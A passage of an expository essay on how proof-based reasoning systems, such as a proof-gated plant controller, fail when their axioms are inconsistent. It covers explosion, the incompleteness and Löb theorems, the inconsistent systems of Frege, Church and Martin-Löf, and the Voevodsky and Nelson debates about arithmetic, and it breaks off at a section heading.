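# Designing Formal Reasoning Systems to Fail Gracefully if Their Axioms Are Inconsistent

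## What a contradiction does to a reasoner that relies on proof

A formal reasoning system starts from axioms, statements it takes for granted, and derives further statements from them by fixed rules. Mathematicians use such systems to define exactly what counts as a proof. Engineers use them to show that a program or circuit behaves as intended, and some autonomous software is designed to act only when it has a proof. These proofs are reliable only if the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never imply both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, a single contradiction makes every statement provable, including false ones. Logicians and computer scientists have worked on several ways to make systems with contradictory axioms fail gracefully, which means that they lose only some of their usefulness or stop before acting on a worthless proof.

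A theory is a set of axioms together with the rules for deriving theorems from them. It is inconsistent if it proves some statement and also its negation, and trivial if it proves every statement in its language. Explosion is the classical rule that a contradiction implies every statement, so it makes any inconsistent theory trivial.

### Four lines from a contradiction to anything

Suppose that a theory proves both P and not-P, and let Q be any other statement, however unrelated.

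1. P (a theorem).
2. Not-P (also a theorem).
3. P or Q (from line 1, by disjunction introduction: if a statement holds, then so does "that statement or some other").
4. Q (from lines 2 and 3, by disjunctive syllogism: if one of two statements holds and it isn't the first, it is the second).

William of Soissons found this argument in the twelfth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), and modern logicians usually associate it with C. I. Lewis. No one in antiquity seems to have held that a contradiction implies everything. According to *Paraconsistent Logics*, that idea seems to have arisen with the discovery of the argument.

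Both rules have had doubters. The Cologne School of the late fifteenth century rejected disjunctive syllogism, and its use in line 4 does look odd. Ruling out P because of not-P makes sense if P is false, but line 1 asserts P, so "P or Q" may be true only because P is. Someone who holds that the premises must already contain the content of the conclusion can object to the earlier step from P to "P or Q", since P does not contain Q. A logic that blocks explosion, by dropping one of these rules or in some other way, is called paraconsistent. Switching to intuitionistic logic, the logic of constructive mathematics, does not help, because explosion holds there too.

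People often reason from inconsistent assumptions without inferring every statement from them. The encyclopedia's example is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which an electron circles the nucleus without radiating energy, even though the theory also includes Maxwell's equations, which require an accelerating electron to radiate. Physicists drew some conclusions from the theory but not others. A program that searches for any valid derivation of a target statement is not selective in this way unless someone designs it to be.

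### The proof gate

A proof gate is a procedure that permits an action, or a successor system, only if a checker accepts a proof that it is safe. For example, a controller in a chemical plant may change a valve setting *a* only after the checker has accepted a proof, in some theory T, of the statement Safe(*a*). Safe(*a*) means that in a given simulation of the plant, the pressure never passes a limit under setting *a*, whatever the inputs. If T's theorems are true and the simulation is faithful, the gate's only errors are refusals of safe settings for which nobody has found a proof.

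Now let T be inconsistent. Put Safe(*a*) in the place of Q, and the four lines become a proof that setting *a* is safe. The same lines work for every other setting, including one that bursts the tank. With "*a* is not safe" in the place of Q they also prove the opposite, but the gate looks only for a proof of safety, so it opens. It would permit a setting that T also proves dangerous. (Later designs refine the gate. This is the bare version.)

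The controller may not fail immediately, because although explosion guarantees that bad proofs exist, the search still has to find one. If the shortest derivation of a contradiction in T is very long, the controller may run for years on proofs that don't depend on it. But once the search has derived both P and not-P, it can prove any setting safe in two more lines, and a search that favours short proofs, or proofs like those that worked before, will keep using the contradiction.

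### Gödel's second theorem

Requiring T to prove its own consistency before the gate opens fails as a precaution, for reasons Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. His method assigns a code number to every formula and proof, so that statements about proofs become statements about numbers. Prov(A) is the arithmetical statement that some number codes a proof of A in T, and Con(T) is the statement that no number codes a proof in T of 0 = 1.

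The second incompleteness theorem then runs as follows. Let T be a consistent theory whose axioms a program can recognise, and which contains enough elementary arithmetic to carry out the coding. Let Prov meet three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives in the form due to Martin Löb:

- if T proves A, then T proves Prov(A);
- T proves that if Prov(A → B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B);
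- T proves that if Prov(A), then Prov(Prov(A)).

Then T does not prove Con(T).

T can find and combine its own proofs, and can reason about doing so, but it cannot rule out that one of them ends in a contradiction. This limit depends on how provability is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes an exception, J. Barkley Rosser's modified notion of provability, which counts a proof of A only if no proof of not-A has a smaller code number. For a consistent theory, this notion gives exactly the same theorems as the ordinary one. But T can prove "T is consistent" in Rosser's sense, because when A and not-A both have proofs, his definition already excludes one of them. Such a proof gives no assurance about the ordinary theorems on which a gate relies.

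An inconsistent theory T proves everything, including Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. If T meets the conditions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a proof of Con(T) within T shows that T is inconsistent. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, adds that a system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence in any case, because someone who doubts the system has no reason to believe it on this point.

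A program that lists the theorems of T will eventually reach a contradiction if there is one, but will run forever if there is none, and no general algorithm settles the question in every case. A gate that refuses very long proofs would need only a proof that T has no contradiction shorter than some length *n*, which Gödel's theorem does not forbid. Chow reports the known bounds for Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. The length of the shortest proof in PA that PA has no contradiction shorter than *n* grows at least as fast as some fixed positive power of *n* and no faster than a polynomial. But such a proof still relies on the axioms whose consistency is in question. Pavel Pudlák and others conjecture that in a weaker theory the proofs would have to grow faster than any polynomial. If they are right, a certificate written in axioms that a doubter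 finds safer would be far longer than the proofs it covers.

### Consistent but false

A consistent theory can be unsound, meaning that some of its theorems are false. Suppose we add the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic (PA). If PA is consistent, the new axiom is false, but the enlarged theory is still consistent. If it were inconsistent, PA would refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The enlarged theory proves that some number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 in PA, and it also proves of each particular number that it does not code one. No formal contradiction results, because a proof is finite and cannot use all of those cases at once.

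*On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (Assadi and Salehi, 2020) uses theories of this kind as examples. Such a theory also proves its own inconsistency, so it proves, for every statement, that a proof of that statement exists. To save time, a designer might let the gate's checker accept a proof of "there is a proof of Safe(*a*)" in place of a proof of Safe(*a*). With these axioms, the gate would then permit every setting, even though the axioms are consistent.

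The situation is much better for the ordinary gate because Safe(*a*) is a universal arithmetical statement, or Π1 statement. Such a statement has the form "every natural number passes this mechanical check", so a single counterexample would refute it. If a consistent theory contains basic arithmetic, every Π1 statement it proves is true.

Basic arithmetic here means Robinson's arithmetic, Q, which has seven simple axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication. Q is weak, but it can carry out any particular finite calculation. Suppose that a theory T containing Q proves "every number passes the check" and that this is false. Then some number, say 4,718, fails. Q can prove this by a finite calculation, so T proves it too. But T also proves that 4,718 passes, so T is inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent theory proves 0 = 1, which is false. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic*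 (2023) therefore states that a theory containing Q is consistent if and only if all its universal theorems are true.

Consistency doesn't similarly prevent a theory from proving false claims that a computation halts. Running a computation can confirm that it halts, but if it never halts, no finite part of the run refutes the claim. For example, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves the false claim that a search for a contradiction in PA will halt. To rule out false halting claims, a theory needs a stronger property, called 1-consistency or Σ1-soundness.

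For many safety claims, consistency is enough to ensure that a proved claim is true. "No input ever leads to a bad state" means that for every input and every number of steps, running the program that far does not reach a bad state, and each case can be checked mechanically. "Every request eventually gets an answer" differs because it contains a halting claim for each request. Assadi and Salehi show that a theory's theorems of this mixed form are all true exactly when the theory is Σ1-sound, so consistency alone does not guarantee their truth.

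If a gate admits only claims that something never happens in the simulation, false axioms cannot make it accept a false claim unless they are inconsistent. A run of the simulation can therefore expose an inconsistency. If the run reaches a state that an accepted theorem ruled out, and the checker works and the theorem was stated correctly, then the axioms are inconsistent. The run provides a proof that the state is reached, which contradicts the theorem.

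### Löb's theorem

Ideally, T would still prove that everything the gate permits is safe. Logicians use the term "reflection principle" for an axiom of this sort, which states that a given theory's theorems are true, or at least that the theory is consistent. The language of T cannot express "everything T proves is true" in a single sentence, so the principle is usually a list with one entry, "if Prov(A), then A", for each statement A. In 1955, Löb settled which of these entries T can prove.

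Let T be a theory as in Gödel's second theorem, whether or not it is consistent. Löb's theorem is that, for every statement A, T proves "if Prov(A), then A" if and only if T proves A.

One direction is trivial, and the other follows from Gödel's result. Suppose T proves "if Prov(A), then A", and add not-A to the axioms. The enlarged theory proves that A has no proof in T. It therefore proves its own consistency, since a contradiction derived from T together with not-A would give a proof of A in T. A theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so the enlarged theory is inconsistent and T proves A.

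For the plant controller, this means that T can prove "if T proves that setting *a* is safe, then *a* is safe" only for settings it already proves safe. T therefore cannot justify the gate in advance, even though Safe(*a*) is a universal statement and would be true whenever T proved it, provided T is consistent. T can prove "if T is consistent and T proves Safe(*a*), then *a* is safe", but it lacks the premise that T is consistent. For the same reason, an agent cannot use its own axioms to justify trusting a successor that reasons from them.

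### The ladder of theories

The missing premise has to come from outside T, usually from a stronger theory. Logicians rank theories by consistency strength, where one theory is at least as strong as another if its consistency implies the other's. The table lists some standard levels, with examples mainly from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Gödel.

| Theory | What it contains | A statement it does not prove, if it is consistent |
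|---|---|---|
| Robinson's arithmetic (Q) | Seven axioms for successor, addition and multiplication, without induction | x + y = y + x for all x and y |
| Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) | Axioms for a large class of computable functions, with induction only for simple formulas | PRA is consistent (PA proves this) |
| Peano arithmetic (PA) | Induction for every property that a first-order formula can express | Goodstein's theorem, that certain sequences of natural numbers always reach 0 |
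| Second-order arithmetic | Variables for sets of numbers as well as for numbers | A theorem of Harvey Friedman's about Borel sets, a family of simply definable sets |
| ZFC | The standard axioms of set theory, with choice | All projective sets, a wider family than the Borel sets, are Lebesgue measurable |
| ZFC with large cardinals | Further axioms asserting that extremely large infinite sets exist | Its own consistency |

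ZFC proves that PA is consistent by constructing the natural numbers and checking that they satisfy the axioms, but this reassures only those who trust ZFC at least that far. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen found a proof that assumes less, using methods that fit into PRA apart from one principle. Chow's version of the principle concerns the ordinals below ε0, which he treats as certain finite nested lists with a natural order. It states that if a program outputs a sequence of these lists that never increases, the sequence eventually stops changing. Neither PA nor PRA with this principle is stronger, since each proves things that the other does not.

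Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medalist, found neither proof convincing, and in a 2010 lecture he said he seriously suspected that someone might one day find an inconsistency in PA. Chow replies that Gentzen's principle rests on a quite ordinary kind of induction, and that anyone who rejects it must also reject much routine mathematics. That seems right by mathematical standards. But every consistency proof assumes something, so the engineer still has to choose what to assume.

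A contradiction in one theory on this ladder carries over to every theory above it, but not necessarily to those below. A contradiction in Q would therefore make every theory above it inconsistent, while one among the large cardinal axioms would leave ZFC as it was. Someone who knows which axioms each theorem needs, which is what reverse mathematics studies, could move down to a lower theory and keep whatever it proves. Chow expects that if PA were inconsistent, mathematicians would most likely analyse the contradiction and move to a system that avoids it. Mathematicians have time to do this, but an unattended gate would keep issuing permissions in the meantime.

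### Other ways to accept a falsehood

A gate may accept something false because its axioms are contradictory, but also because its checker is faulty. People write formal proofs in programs called proof assistants, which check finished proofs with a component called the kernel. A bug in the kernel can let through a "proof" that breaks the rules. If it lets through a proof of 0 = 1, the practical effect is the same as explosion, since anyone can use the false theorem in further proofs. The repair is different because the axioms can stay. Once someone has corrected the kernel, it can recheck the stored proofs.

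Even when nothing is wrong with the axioms or the checker, a theorem's statement may not express what its writer meant. The plant's engineers may have entered the pressure limit in the wrong unit, or the simulation may leave out a pipe. A subtler mistake is a theorem of the form "under conditions C, the setting is safe" in which the conditions C contradict one another. The theorem is true and its proof is correct, but it applies to no situation. Its contradictory conditions imply any conclusion by explosion, even though the axioms are consistent, so work on the foundations would not catch the mistake. A second, independently written checker would expose many kernel bugs, but it would also accept the badly stated theorem.

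### Four points of comparison

Proposals for limiting the damage intervene at different points, but they can be compared on four properties. Containment is whether a contradiction spreads to every statement, only to those that share its subject matter, or only to those whose proofs use the offending axioms. Detection is how anyone notices the problem, whether through a derived contradiction, a counterexample to a theorem, or a disagreement between two checkers. Fallback is what the system does afterwards, such as switching to a weaker theory, keeping the theorems that survive in it, or refusing to act. Loss is what the protection gives up even when the axioms are consistent, such as theorems that no longer have proofs, faster checking, or safe actions that the system blocks.

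The bare proof gate does badly on the first three. A contradiction affects every permission the gate can give. The gate does not detect contradictions because it never looks for a proof that an action is unsafe, so an operator may discover the problem only when a certified setting fails. It also keeps no record of which axioms a permission used, so there is nothing smaller to fall back on. However, it requires nothing beyond the proofs themselves, and it accepts every proof in T as long as T is consistent.

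## Frege, Church and Martin-Löf: foundations that were in fact contradictory

The best-known foundations for mathematics that turned out to be inconsistent are Gottlob Frege's system of 1893, Alonzo Church's of 1932 and Per Martin-Löf's of 1971. A contradiction in these systems implies every statement, so each could prove anything. Much of the work still survived, because people could separate it from the failed axioms.

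### Basic Law V

Frege wanted to show that arithmetic is part of logic. His *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (*Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, two volumes, 1893 and 1903) derives the laws of the natural numbers in a formal system that is, in modern terms, second-order logic with one further axiom. Second-order logic allows general statements about concepts as well as objects. Its comprehension principle is that every condition expressible in the language, such as "x is odd and greater than 5", determines a concept.

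Frege also needed objects to serve as the numbers, and he took them from extensions. The extension of a concept F, written εF, is roughly the set of objects that fall under it. The extra axiom, Basic Law V, states when two extensions are the same:

εF = εG if and only if exactly the same objects fall under F and G.

For example, "x + 4 = 5" and "x + 2² = 5" have the same extension, because the same number satisfies both. The law leads to a contradiction in a few steps, though it looks harmless.

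1. Let R be the concept "x is the extension of some concept that x does not fall under", and let r be the extension of R.
2. Suppose that r falls under R. Then r is the extension of some concept F that r does not fall under.
3. F and R both have the extension r, so by Basic Law V the same objects fall under both. Since r does not fall under F, it does not fall under R either, which contradicts the supposition.
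4. So r does not fall under R.
5. But now r is the extension of a concept that r does not fall under, namely R itself. That is the condition for falling under R, so r does fall under R.

In the language of sets, r is the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Bertrand Russell found the contradiction in 1901 while studying Georg Cantor's proof that there is no largest infinite number. Cantor had shown that any collection has more subcollections than members, so there are more collections of objects than objects. Basic Law V requires a different object for every collection, which is therefore impossible.

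### The letter of 1902 and a failed repair

Russell wrote to Frege on 16 June 1902, when the second volume of the *Grundgesetze* was in press. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* recounts, Frege saw the difficulty immediately and replied that his Law V was false. He then hurriedly added an appendix proposing a repair. Under the amended law, two concepts have the same extension if they agree on every object other than their extensions. This blocks step 3 above, since r is the object on which F and R may now disagree.

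The amended law also led to a contradiction. The encyclopedia's supplement, *Frege's and Russell's Ways Out of the Paradox*, traces the refutation to Stanisław Leśniewski, with later versions by W. V. Quine, Peter Geach and others. The law can hold only if there is at most one object, but Frege's system already contains two, because he counted the truth values True and False as objects. Roy Cook's *Diagonalization, the Liar Paradox, and the Inconsistency of the Formal System* shows that the amendment also allows a second contradiction, through a version of the sentence "this sentence is false". Frege had designed the repair only to stop Russell's contradiction. According to *Frege's Logic After the Paradox*, another supplement, he abandoned the repair before its failure became widely known and went on teaching logic, but he never again set out a complete system.

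### What survived of Frege's arithmetic

Frege made very little essential use of Basic Law V. He needed it to derive a statement that logicians now call Hume's Principle, by which two concepts have the same number exactly when one can pair off the objects under the first with those under the second, leaving none over. From that principle, he could derive the axioms of arithmetic using only second-order logic, a result logicians now call Frege's theorem. Richard Kimberly Heck (1995), in *Frege's Principle*, concluded that the other appeals to extensions in the proofs of the *Grundgesetze* are conveniences that can be eliminated.

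The numbers can be constructed without mentioning extensions. Zero is the number of things that are not identical to themselves. One is the number of things identical to zero, two is the number of things identical to zero or one, and so on. The successor of any natural number n is the number of numbers from zero up to n, so the series never ends.

Hume's Principle resembles Basic Law V in attaching an object to every concept, but it lets many concepts share a number. Suppose that the only objects are the natural numbers and one extra object, ∞, and that the number of a concept is its count of instances if that count is finite, and ∞ otherwise. Hume's Principle is then true, because any two infinite collections of these objects can be paired off, whereas Basic Law V would need far more objects than there are. This argument assumes some facts about sets of natural numbers, so it proves only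 relative consistency. George Boolos showed in 1987 that second-order logic with Hume's Principle is consistent if second-order arithmetic is. *Logicism in the 21st Century* (2005) regards that as all the assurance one can reasonably demand.

It took a long time to become common knowledge that arithmetic can be derived from Hume's Principle without Basic Law V. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Theorem and Foundations for Arithmetic* (1998) reports that Geach claimed in 1955 that the derivation was possible, that Charles Parsons noted in 1965 that Hume's Principle was strong enough, and that Crispin Wright carried out most of the derivation in 1983. Heck showed only in 1993 that Frege's own proofs made no essential use of Basic Law V once he had derived Hume's Principle.

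Frege himself seems to have known this. In a 1902 letter to Russell, he considered dropping extensions and adopting something like Hume's Principle as an axiom, but thought the same difficulties would arise. Heck thinks the difficulty was that Hume's Principle settles whether the number of Fs is the number of Gs, but not whether the number of Fs is Julius Caesar. This was a serious gap for a philosopher trying to explain what numbers are, but someone who only wanted reliable arithmetic could have ignored it and made the switch in 1902.

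### Keeping Basic Law V instead

One can also avoid the contradiction by keeping Basic Law V in full and restricting comprehension. Heck (1996), in *The Consistency of Predicative Fragments of Frege's Grundgesetze der Arithmetik*, let a condition determine a concept only if it does not generalise over concepts, a restriction logicians call predicative. The condition that defines R contains "some concept", so it no longer determines a concept. The extension r still exists, and steps 2 to 4 still prove that r does not satisfy the condition. Step 5 fails because R is no longer among the concepts that "some concept" covers. Heck proved the resulting theory consistent by building a model from the natural numbers.

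The resulting theory is much weaker. It can reproduce Robinson's arithmetic, Q, and somewhat more, but Albert Visser established in 2009 that it is far weaker than primitive recursive arithmetic. Luís Cruz-Filipe and Fernando Ferreira proved its consistency in *The finitistic consistency of Heck's predicative Fregean system*, using only elementary reasoning about finite objects. The proof is reassuring, but it also confirms that the theory is weak, since a theory that contained such reasoning could prove its own consistency. *Amending Frege's Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (2002) recovers Peano arithmetic by adding an axiom about concepts true of only finitely many things.

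Frege's system can be made consistent either by restricting comprehension or by dropping Basic Law V, so the contradiction does not identify which axiom to remove. Someone has to decide, and the decision determines how much arithmetic remains. Most mathematicians instead followed Ernst Zermelo, whose 1908 axioms let a condition pick out members only from a set that already exists. ZFC descends from those axioms.

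### Church's logic and the lambda calculus

In *A Set of Postulates for the Foundation of Logic* (1932), Church tried to avoid contradictions like Russell's paradox by restricting the law of excluded middle, the rule that every statement is either true or false. His basic notion was the function. In his notation, λx.x+1 is the function that adds one to its argument. A function could take any expression as an argument, including itself.

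Church thought at first that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem might not apply to his system, because it differed so much from the systems Gödel had studied. He acknowledged in 1933 that the system might be inconsistent, and in 1935 his student Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser proved that it was. Kleene (1981) later remarked that Church had been right about the theorem, since the system is inconsistent and therefore contains a proof of its own consistency.

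Their proof adapted Richard's paradox, which concerns lists of definable things. The system could list every function on the natural numbers that it proved to have a value everywhere. It could then define a new function whose value at n is one more than the nth function's value at n. This new function is also on the list, say in qth place, so its value at q is one more than itself.

Haskell Curry published a much shorter derivation of a contradiction in 1942, in *The Inconsistency of Certain Formal Logics*. Self-application lets one build a statement C that is equivalent to "if C, then Q", where Q is any statement. If we assume C, then "if C, then Q" holds, and so Q holds. This proves "if C, then Q" without the assumption. But that statement is equivalent to C, so C holds, and therefore Q does too. The argument uses neither negation nor excluded middle, so restricting either of them does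 not protect a system that allows these steps.

In 1935 Church isolated the part of his system that deals only with functions and proved it consistent, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lambda Calculi*. In 1936 he published a revised version, the untyped lambda calculus. In the same paper he proposed a definition of computability and proved that no general procedure can decide whether a formula is provable.

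The calculus can still express self-reference, but this does not lead to a contradiction. The function N = λx.not(x x) applies its argument to itself and puts "not" in front. Applying N to itself gives not(N N), then not(not(N N)), and so on without end. If "not" means negation and N N is a statement, then N N is equivalent to its own negation. In the bare calculus, "not" is only a symbol, and N N describes a computation that never finishes. Consistency is also a weaker condition here, requiring only that the rules do not make all expressions equal.

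The lambda calculus survived the inconsistency of Church's logic, but it did not serve his original purpose of providing a foundation for logic. A controller that used his logic to certify valve settings could not have fallen back on the lambda calculus, which can compute functions but cannot prove that a setting is safe.

### Martin-Löf's type of all types

Martin-Löf's theory is a foundation for constructive mathematics in which every object belongs to a type. It treats a proposition as the type of its proofs, so proving a proposition means constructing an object of that type. Falsehood is a type with no objects. The first version also contained a type V of all types, including V itself.

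Martin-Löf had an argument that computing any term of the theory always ends, a property called normalisation. Normalisation normally implies consistency, because no fully computed term could belong to the empty type. In 1971 Jean-Yves Girard found a term of the empty type whose computation does not end, so the theory was inconsistent despite the argument. *Polymorphism and the obstinate circularity of second order logic* (2017) examines the failed argument as part of a study of circularity in such proofs.

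Martin-Löf, in *An Intuitionistic Theory of Types*, presents a modified version of Girard's paradox.

1. Consider orderings that have no infinite descending chain. Since V contains every type, there is a type U of all such orderings.
2. Count an ordering A as smaller than B if there is an order-preserving map from A into B whose values all lie below one particular element of B.
3. This relation has no infinite descending chain either, because a descending chain of orderings would produce a descending chain of elements inside the first one. So U, ordered in this way, is itself one of the orderings in U.
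4. Every ordering A is smaller than U. To see this, map each element a of A to the part of A that lies below a. All these parts are smaller than A, which is an element of U.
5. So U is smaller than U. Repeating U forever then gives an infinite descending chain, which step 3 ruled out.

The argument resembles Cesare Burali-Forti's 1897 argument about the set of all ordinal numbers (the numbers that measure the length of such orderings). nLab's *Burali-Forti's paradox* compares the two. The argument implies that every type in Martin-Löf's theory has an object, as Erik Palmgren notes, so every proposition has a proof.

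The revised theory keeps V but makes it a universe, a type whose objects are only the "small" types. V and U are both large, so U is not among the orderings it collects. Martin-Löf called the change drastic. Unlike the first version, the revised theory did not contain simple type theory, and its strength fell to about that of predicative analysis, a restricted theory of the real numbers. Later versions and the type theory of the Lean proof assistant have a hierarchy of universes, each an object of the next. *'Type' Is Not a Type*, by Albert Meyer and Mark Reinhold, criticised programming languages that still assumed a type of all types.

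Adding an axiom to a logic with universes can still make it inconsistent, even when a similar axiom is safe. The proof assistant Coq can safely accept excluded middle for propositions, but if the small types that hold data may also quantify over all types, a form of excluded middle that returns its answer as data leads to a contradiction. *Four Paradoxes and a Proof Assistant* (2026) describes machine-checked versions of several paradoxes, including one based on a simplification by Antonius Hurkens that derives falsehood in fewer than thirty lines. A proof search could plausibly find a derivation this short.

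### How people found the contradictions and recovered

| System | Contradiction | Dropped | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frege's *Grundgesetze*, 1893 | 1901, reported in 1902, Russell | Basic Law V | Arithmetic, derived from Hume's Principle |
| Church's logic, 1932 | 1935, Kleene and Rosser | The logical axioms | The lambda calculus |
| Martin-Löf's type theory, 1971 | 1971, Girard | The type of all types | Most of the other rules, with universes of small types |

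Russell, Kleene and Rosser, and Girard each found a contradiction by taking a known argument about self-reference or infinite size and asking whether the new system could express it. None of these problems was discovered because the system had produced a wrong sum. An operator who waited for a visibly wrong result might have discovered the problem much later.

Recovery depended on knowing which results used which axiom. Frege wrote out his proofs in full and numbered his theorems, so Heck could check ninety years later where Basic Law V was essential. Church could detach his theory of functions because it did not use the logical axioms. The systems supplied only the written proofs, and people traced the dependencies by hand. This tracing has to be done outside the theory, because an inconsistent theory proves both "this theorem does not depend on Basic Law V" and its negation. Some databases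 now record such dependencies automatically.

Three successful repairs may also be a biased sample, since logicians remember inconsistent systems that left something useful behind. Nothing useful could be salvaged from Frege's amended law, for example. In February 1906, Russell thought the whole problem was solved by his substitutional theory, which tried to do without classes by substituting objects into propositions. He then derived a contradiction in it, altered it, and finally gave it up for his theory of types.

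The three cases were also favourable to recovery. People trusted arithmetic long before Frege, so they had independent reasons to think his theorems about numbers worth rescuing. Engineers at a chemical plant would have no such guide to which of ten thousand certified settings were safe. The examples show that a great deal can survive when proofs use a bad axiom at only a few identifiable points, but they do not show how often that happens. If nearly every proof used the axiom, even a perfect record of dependencies would leave almost no results to rely on.

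## Edward Nelson's 2011 claim that arithmetic is inconsistent

Mathematicians have used Giuseppe Peano's axioms for the natural numbers since 1889, and very few expect anyone to find a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA). Vladimir Voevodsky and Edward Nelson, both in Princeton, took the possibility seriously. Voevodsky raised it in a lecture in 2010, and a year later Nelson announced a proof that PA is inconsistent. Nelson withdrew the claim within days, after Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found an error.

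### Voevodsky's lecture

Voevodsky (2010) gave the talk *What if Current Foundations of Mathematics are Inconsistent?* on 25 September 2010 at the Institute for Advanced Study's eightieth-anniversary celebration. Rodriguez Caballero (2018), in *PA inconsistencies*, lists the three responses to Gödel's second theorem that Voevodsky considered. The first is that if we somehow know that PA is consistent, we should be able to turn that knowledge into a proof, and then the theorem is false as stated. The second is that we can know things that are provably unprovable. The third, which Voevodsky defended, is that our sense of knowing is an illusion and PA may be inconsistent.

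Logicians complained that Voevodsky had misstated Gödel's theorem. According to Tennant (2011), in *comment on the video of the lecture by Voevodsky at IAS*, Voevodsky claimed on a slide that it is impossible to prove the consistency of any system at least as strong as first-order arithmetic. Gödel ruled out only a proof within the system itself, and ZFC does prove that PA is consistent. Harvey Friedman then asked Voevodsky whether he really considered the consistency of PA an open question. Voevodsky replied that the inconsistency of PA is an open and very interesting problem, but that its consistency is not interesting because Gödel showed that nobody can prove it (*But WHAT is an open problem in mathematics?*, 2011).

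In a comment on that post, Timothy Chow compared this with the usual attitude to measurable cardinals, a kind of very large infinite set. Nobody expects to prove from accepted axioms that measurable cardinals are consistent, but someone might still find a contradiction. Chow thought it idiosyncratic to treat PA the same way, since PA can be proved consistent in ordinary mathematics.

Messing (2011), replying to Tennant, thought the critics had missed the purpose of the lecture, which was to ask how mathematics could survive if PA failed. Voevodsky suggested that people might go on using an inconsistent system to find proofs, provided they had a more reliable way to certify each one. Vera Pacheco (2011), in *Voevodsky and inconsistent systems*, gives a toy example in which a consistent logic is extended with the axiom that any formula of 20 symbols implies a contradiction. The new system is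 inconsistent, but the bad axiom is itself longer than 20 symbols, so a proof that contains no formula longer than that cannot have used it, and checking the lengths of the formulas is enough to certify the proof.

Sarnat (2011) pointed out in reply that the proof assistant Coq works in a similar way. Its underlying language allows recursive definitions that never finish, and someone could use these to "prove" false statements. So Coq accepts a proof only if the recursive functions in it pass a further check.

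Similarly, a controller for a chemical plant could search for safety proofs in a strong theory but change a valve setting only after a checker for a weaker theory had accepted the proof. A contradiction in the strong theory might then waste search time, but it could not cause a change to the valve setting. However, the controller would be unable to use any setting whose safety only the strong theory can prove.

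The certifying theory also has to be safer than the one it guards against. Voevodsky favoured constructive type theory, but Raatikainen (2011), in *"Salvaging" Voevodsky's talk*, noted that Martin-Löf's type theory without universes is consistent if and only if PA is. With one universe, it proves PA consistent. If PA were inconsistent, both versions would be too.

Voevodsky had also looked for a contradiction. In *Notes on inconsistency* (2010), which he began seven weeks before the lecture, he sketched a way to construct in Coq a statement equal to its own negation. Such a statement would show that set theory is inconsistent. He planned to number all the properties of natural numbers that Coq can define, and then define a property that differs from every one of them. One obstacle was that the only known proof that Coq's checker always finishes assumes set theory is consistent.

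### Nelson's doubts about induction

Nelson distinguished numerals from numbers. A numeral is a string such as 0, S0 or SS0, where S means "the successor of". Suppose that 0 has some property, and that whenever x has it, so does Sx. We can then prove without an axiom of induction that SSS0 has the property, by applying the second fact three times. PA's induction axiom lets us conclude that every number has the property.

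Nelson (2015), in *Elements*, argues that this step relies on an unproved belief that every number is equal to some numeral. Consider superexponentiation, which produces towers of powers: the tower of four 2s is 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 to the power 2, or 65,536. The definition provides rules for rewriting any such expression as a numeral. For tall towers, though, we can state the number of rewriting steps only by using expressions of the same kind, and to prove that the rewriting ends we need induction. Nelson's complaint was that this is circular, not that the numbers are too large to exist. (In his notation, the tower of six 2s takes only eleven symbols.)

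Nelson was more comfortable with a restricted kind of recursion. Stephen Bellantoni, Stephen Cook and Daniel Leivant had shown that recursion only on numbers already fully constructed yields exactly the functions that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Nelson took this as evidence of a real boundary between recursions that build on finished numbers and those that use numbers not yet constructed, which, in his phrase, count chickens before they hatch.

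A principle can lack a satisfactory justification and still never lead to a contradiction, so none of this shows that PA is inconsistent. Nelson needed a derivation of 0 = 1, and he looked for one in a new proof of Gödel's second theorem.

### Program length and the surprise examination

The Kolmogorov complexity of a number x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that outputs x and stops. A number consisting of a million 9s has low complexity, because a short program can print it. Most numbers of that size have no description much shorter than their own digits.

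Gregory Chaitin proved that any consistent theory T with enough arithmetic has some limit L for which it cannot prove that any number x has complexity K(x) > L, although infinitely many numbers do. The proof uses a program that goes through all the proofs in T until it finds one of "K(x) > L" for some x, and then outputs that x. Nelson called this a Chaitin machine. The program has to contain T's rules and the number L, but writing down L takes only about log L bits, so for large L the whole program is shorter than L bits. If it ever output a number x, then K(x) would be at most L, and T would contain a proof of this that traces the program's run. T would also contain a proof that K(x) > L, so it would be inconsistent.

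*The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Kritchman and Raz, 2010) combines this with an old puzzle. A teacher announces that there will be an exam next week, on a day the students won't be able to predict. It cannot be on Friday, since by Thursday night they would know. With Friday ruled out, it cannot be on Thursday either, and so on back to Monday.

Kritchman and Raz replace the day of the exam with the number m of integers from 0 to 2^(L+1) whose complexity is greater than L.

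1. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits, so some integer in the range has no program that short. T can prove that m is at least 1.
2. Suppose that m is exactly 1. Every integer but one then has a short program, and T can prove this by running those programs. By elimination, T can prove that the remaining integer x has K(x) > L.
3. By Chaitin's theorem, that is impossible if T is consistent. So if T is consistent, m is at least 2.
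4. Now suppose that T proves its own consistency. Then T proves that m is at least 2. The same reasoning rules out m = 2, then m = 3, and eventually every possible value.

A theory that proves its own consistency is therefore inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Unlike Gödel's proof, this argument does not use a self-referential sentence.

### How Nelson hoped to derive a contradiction

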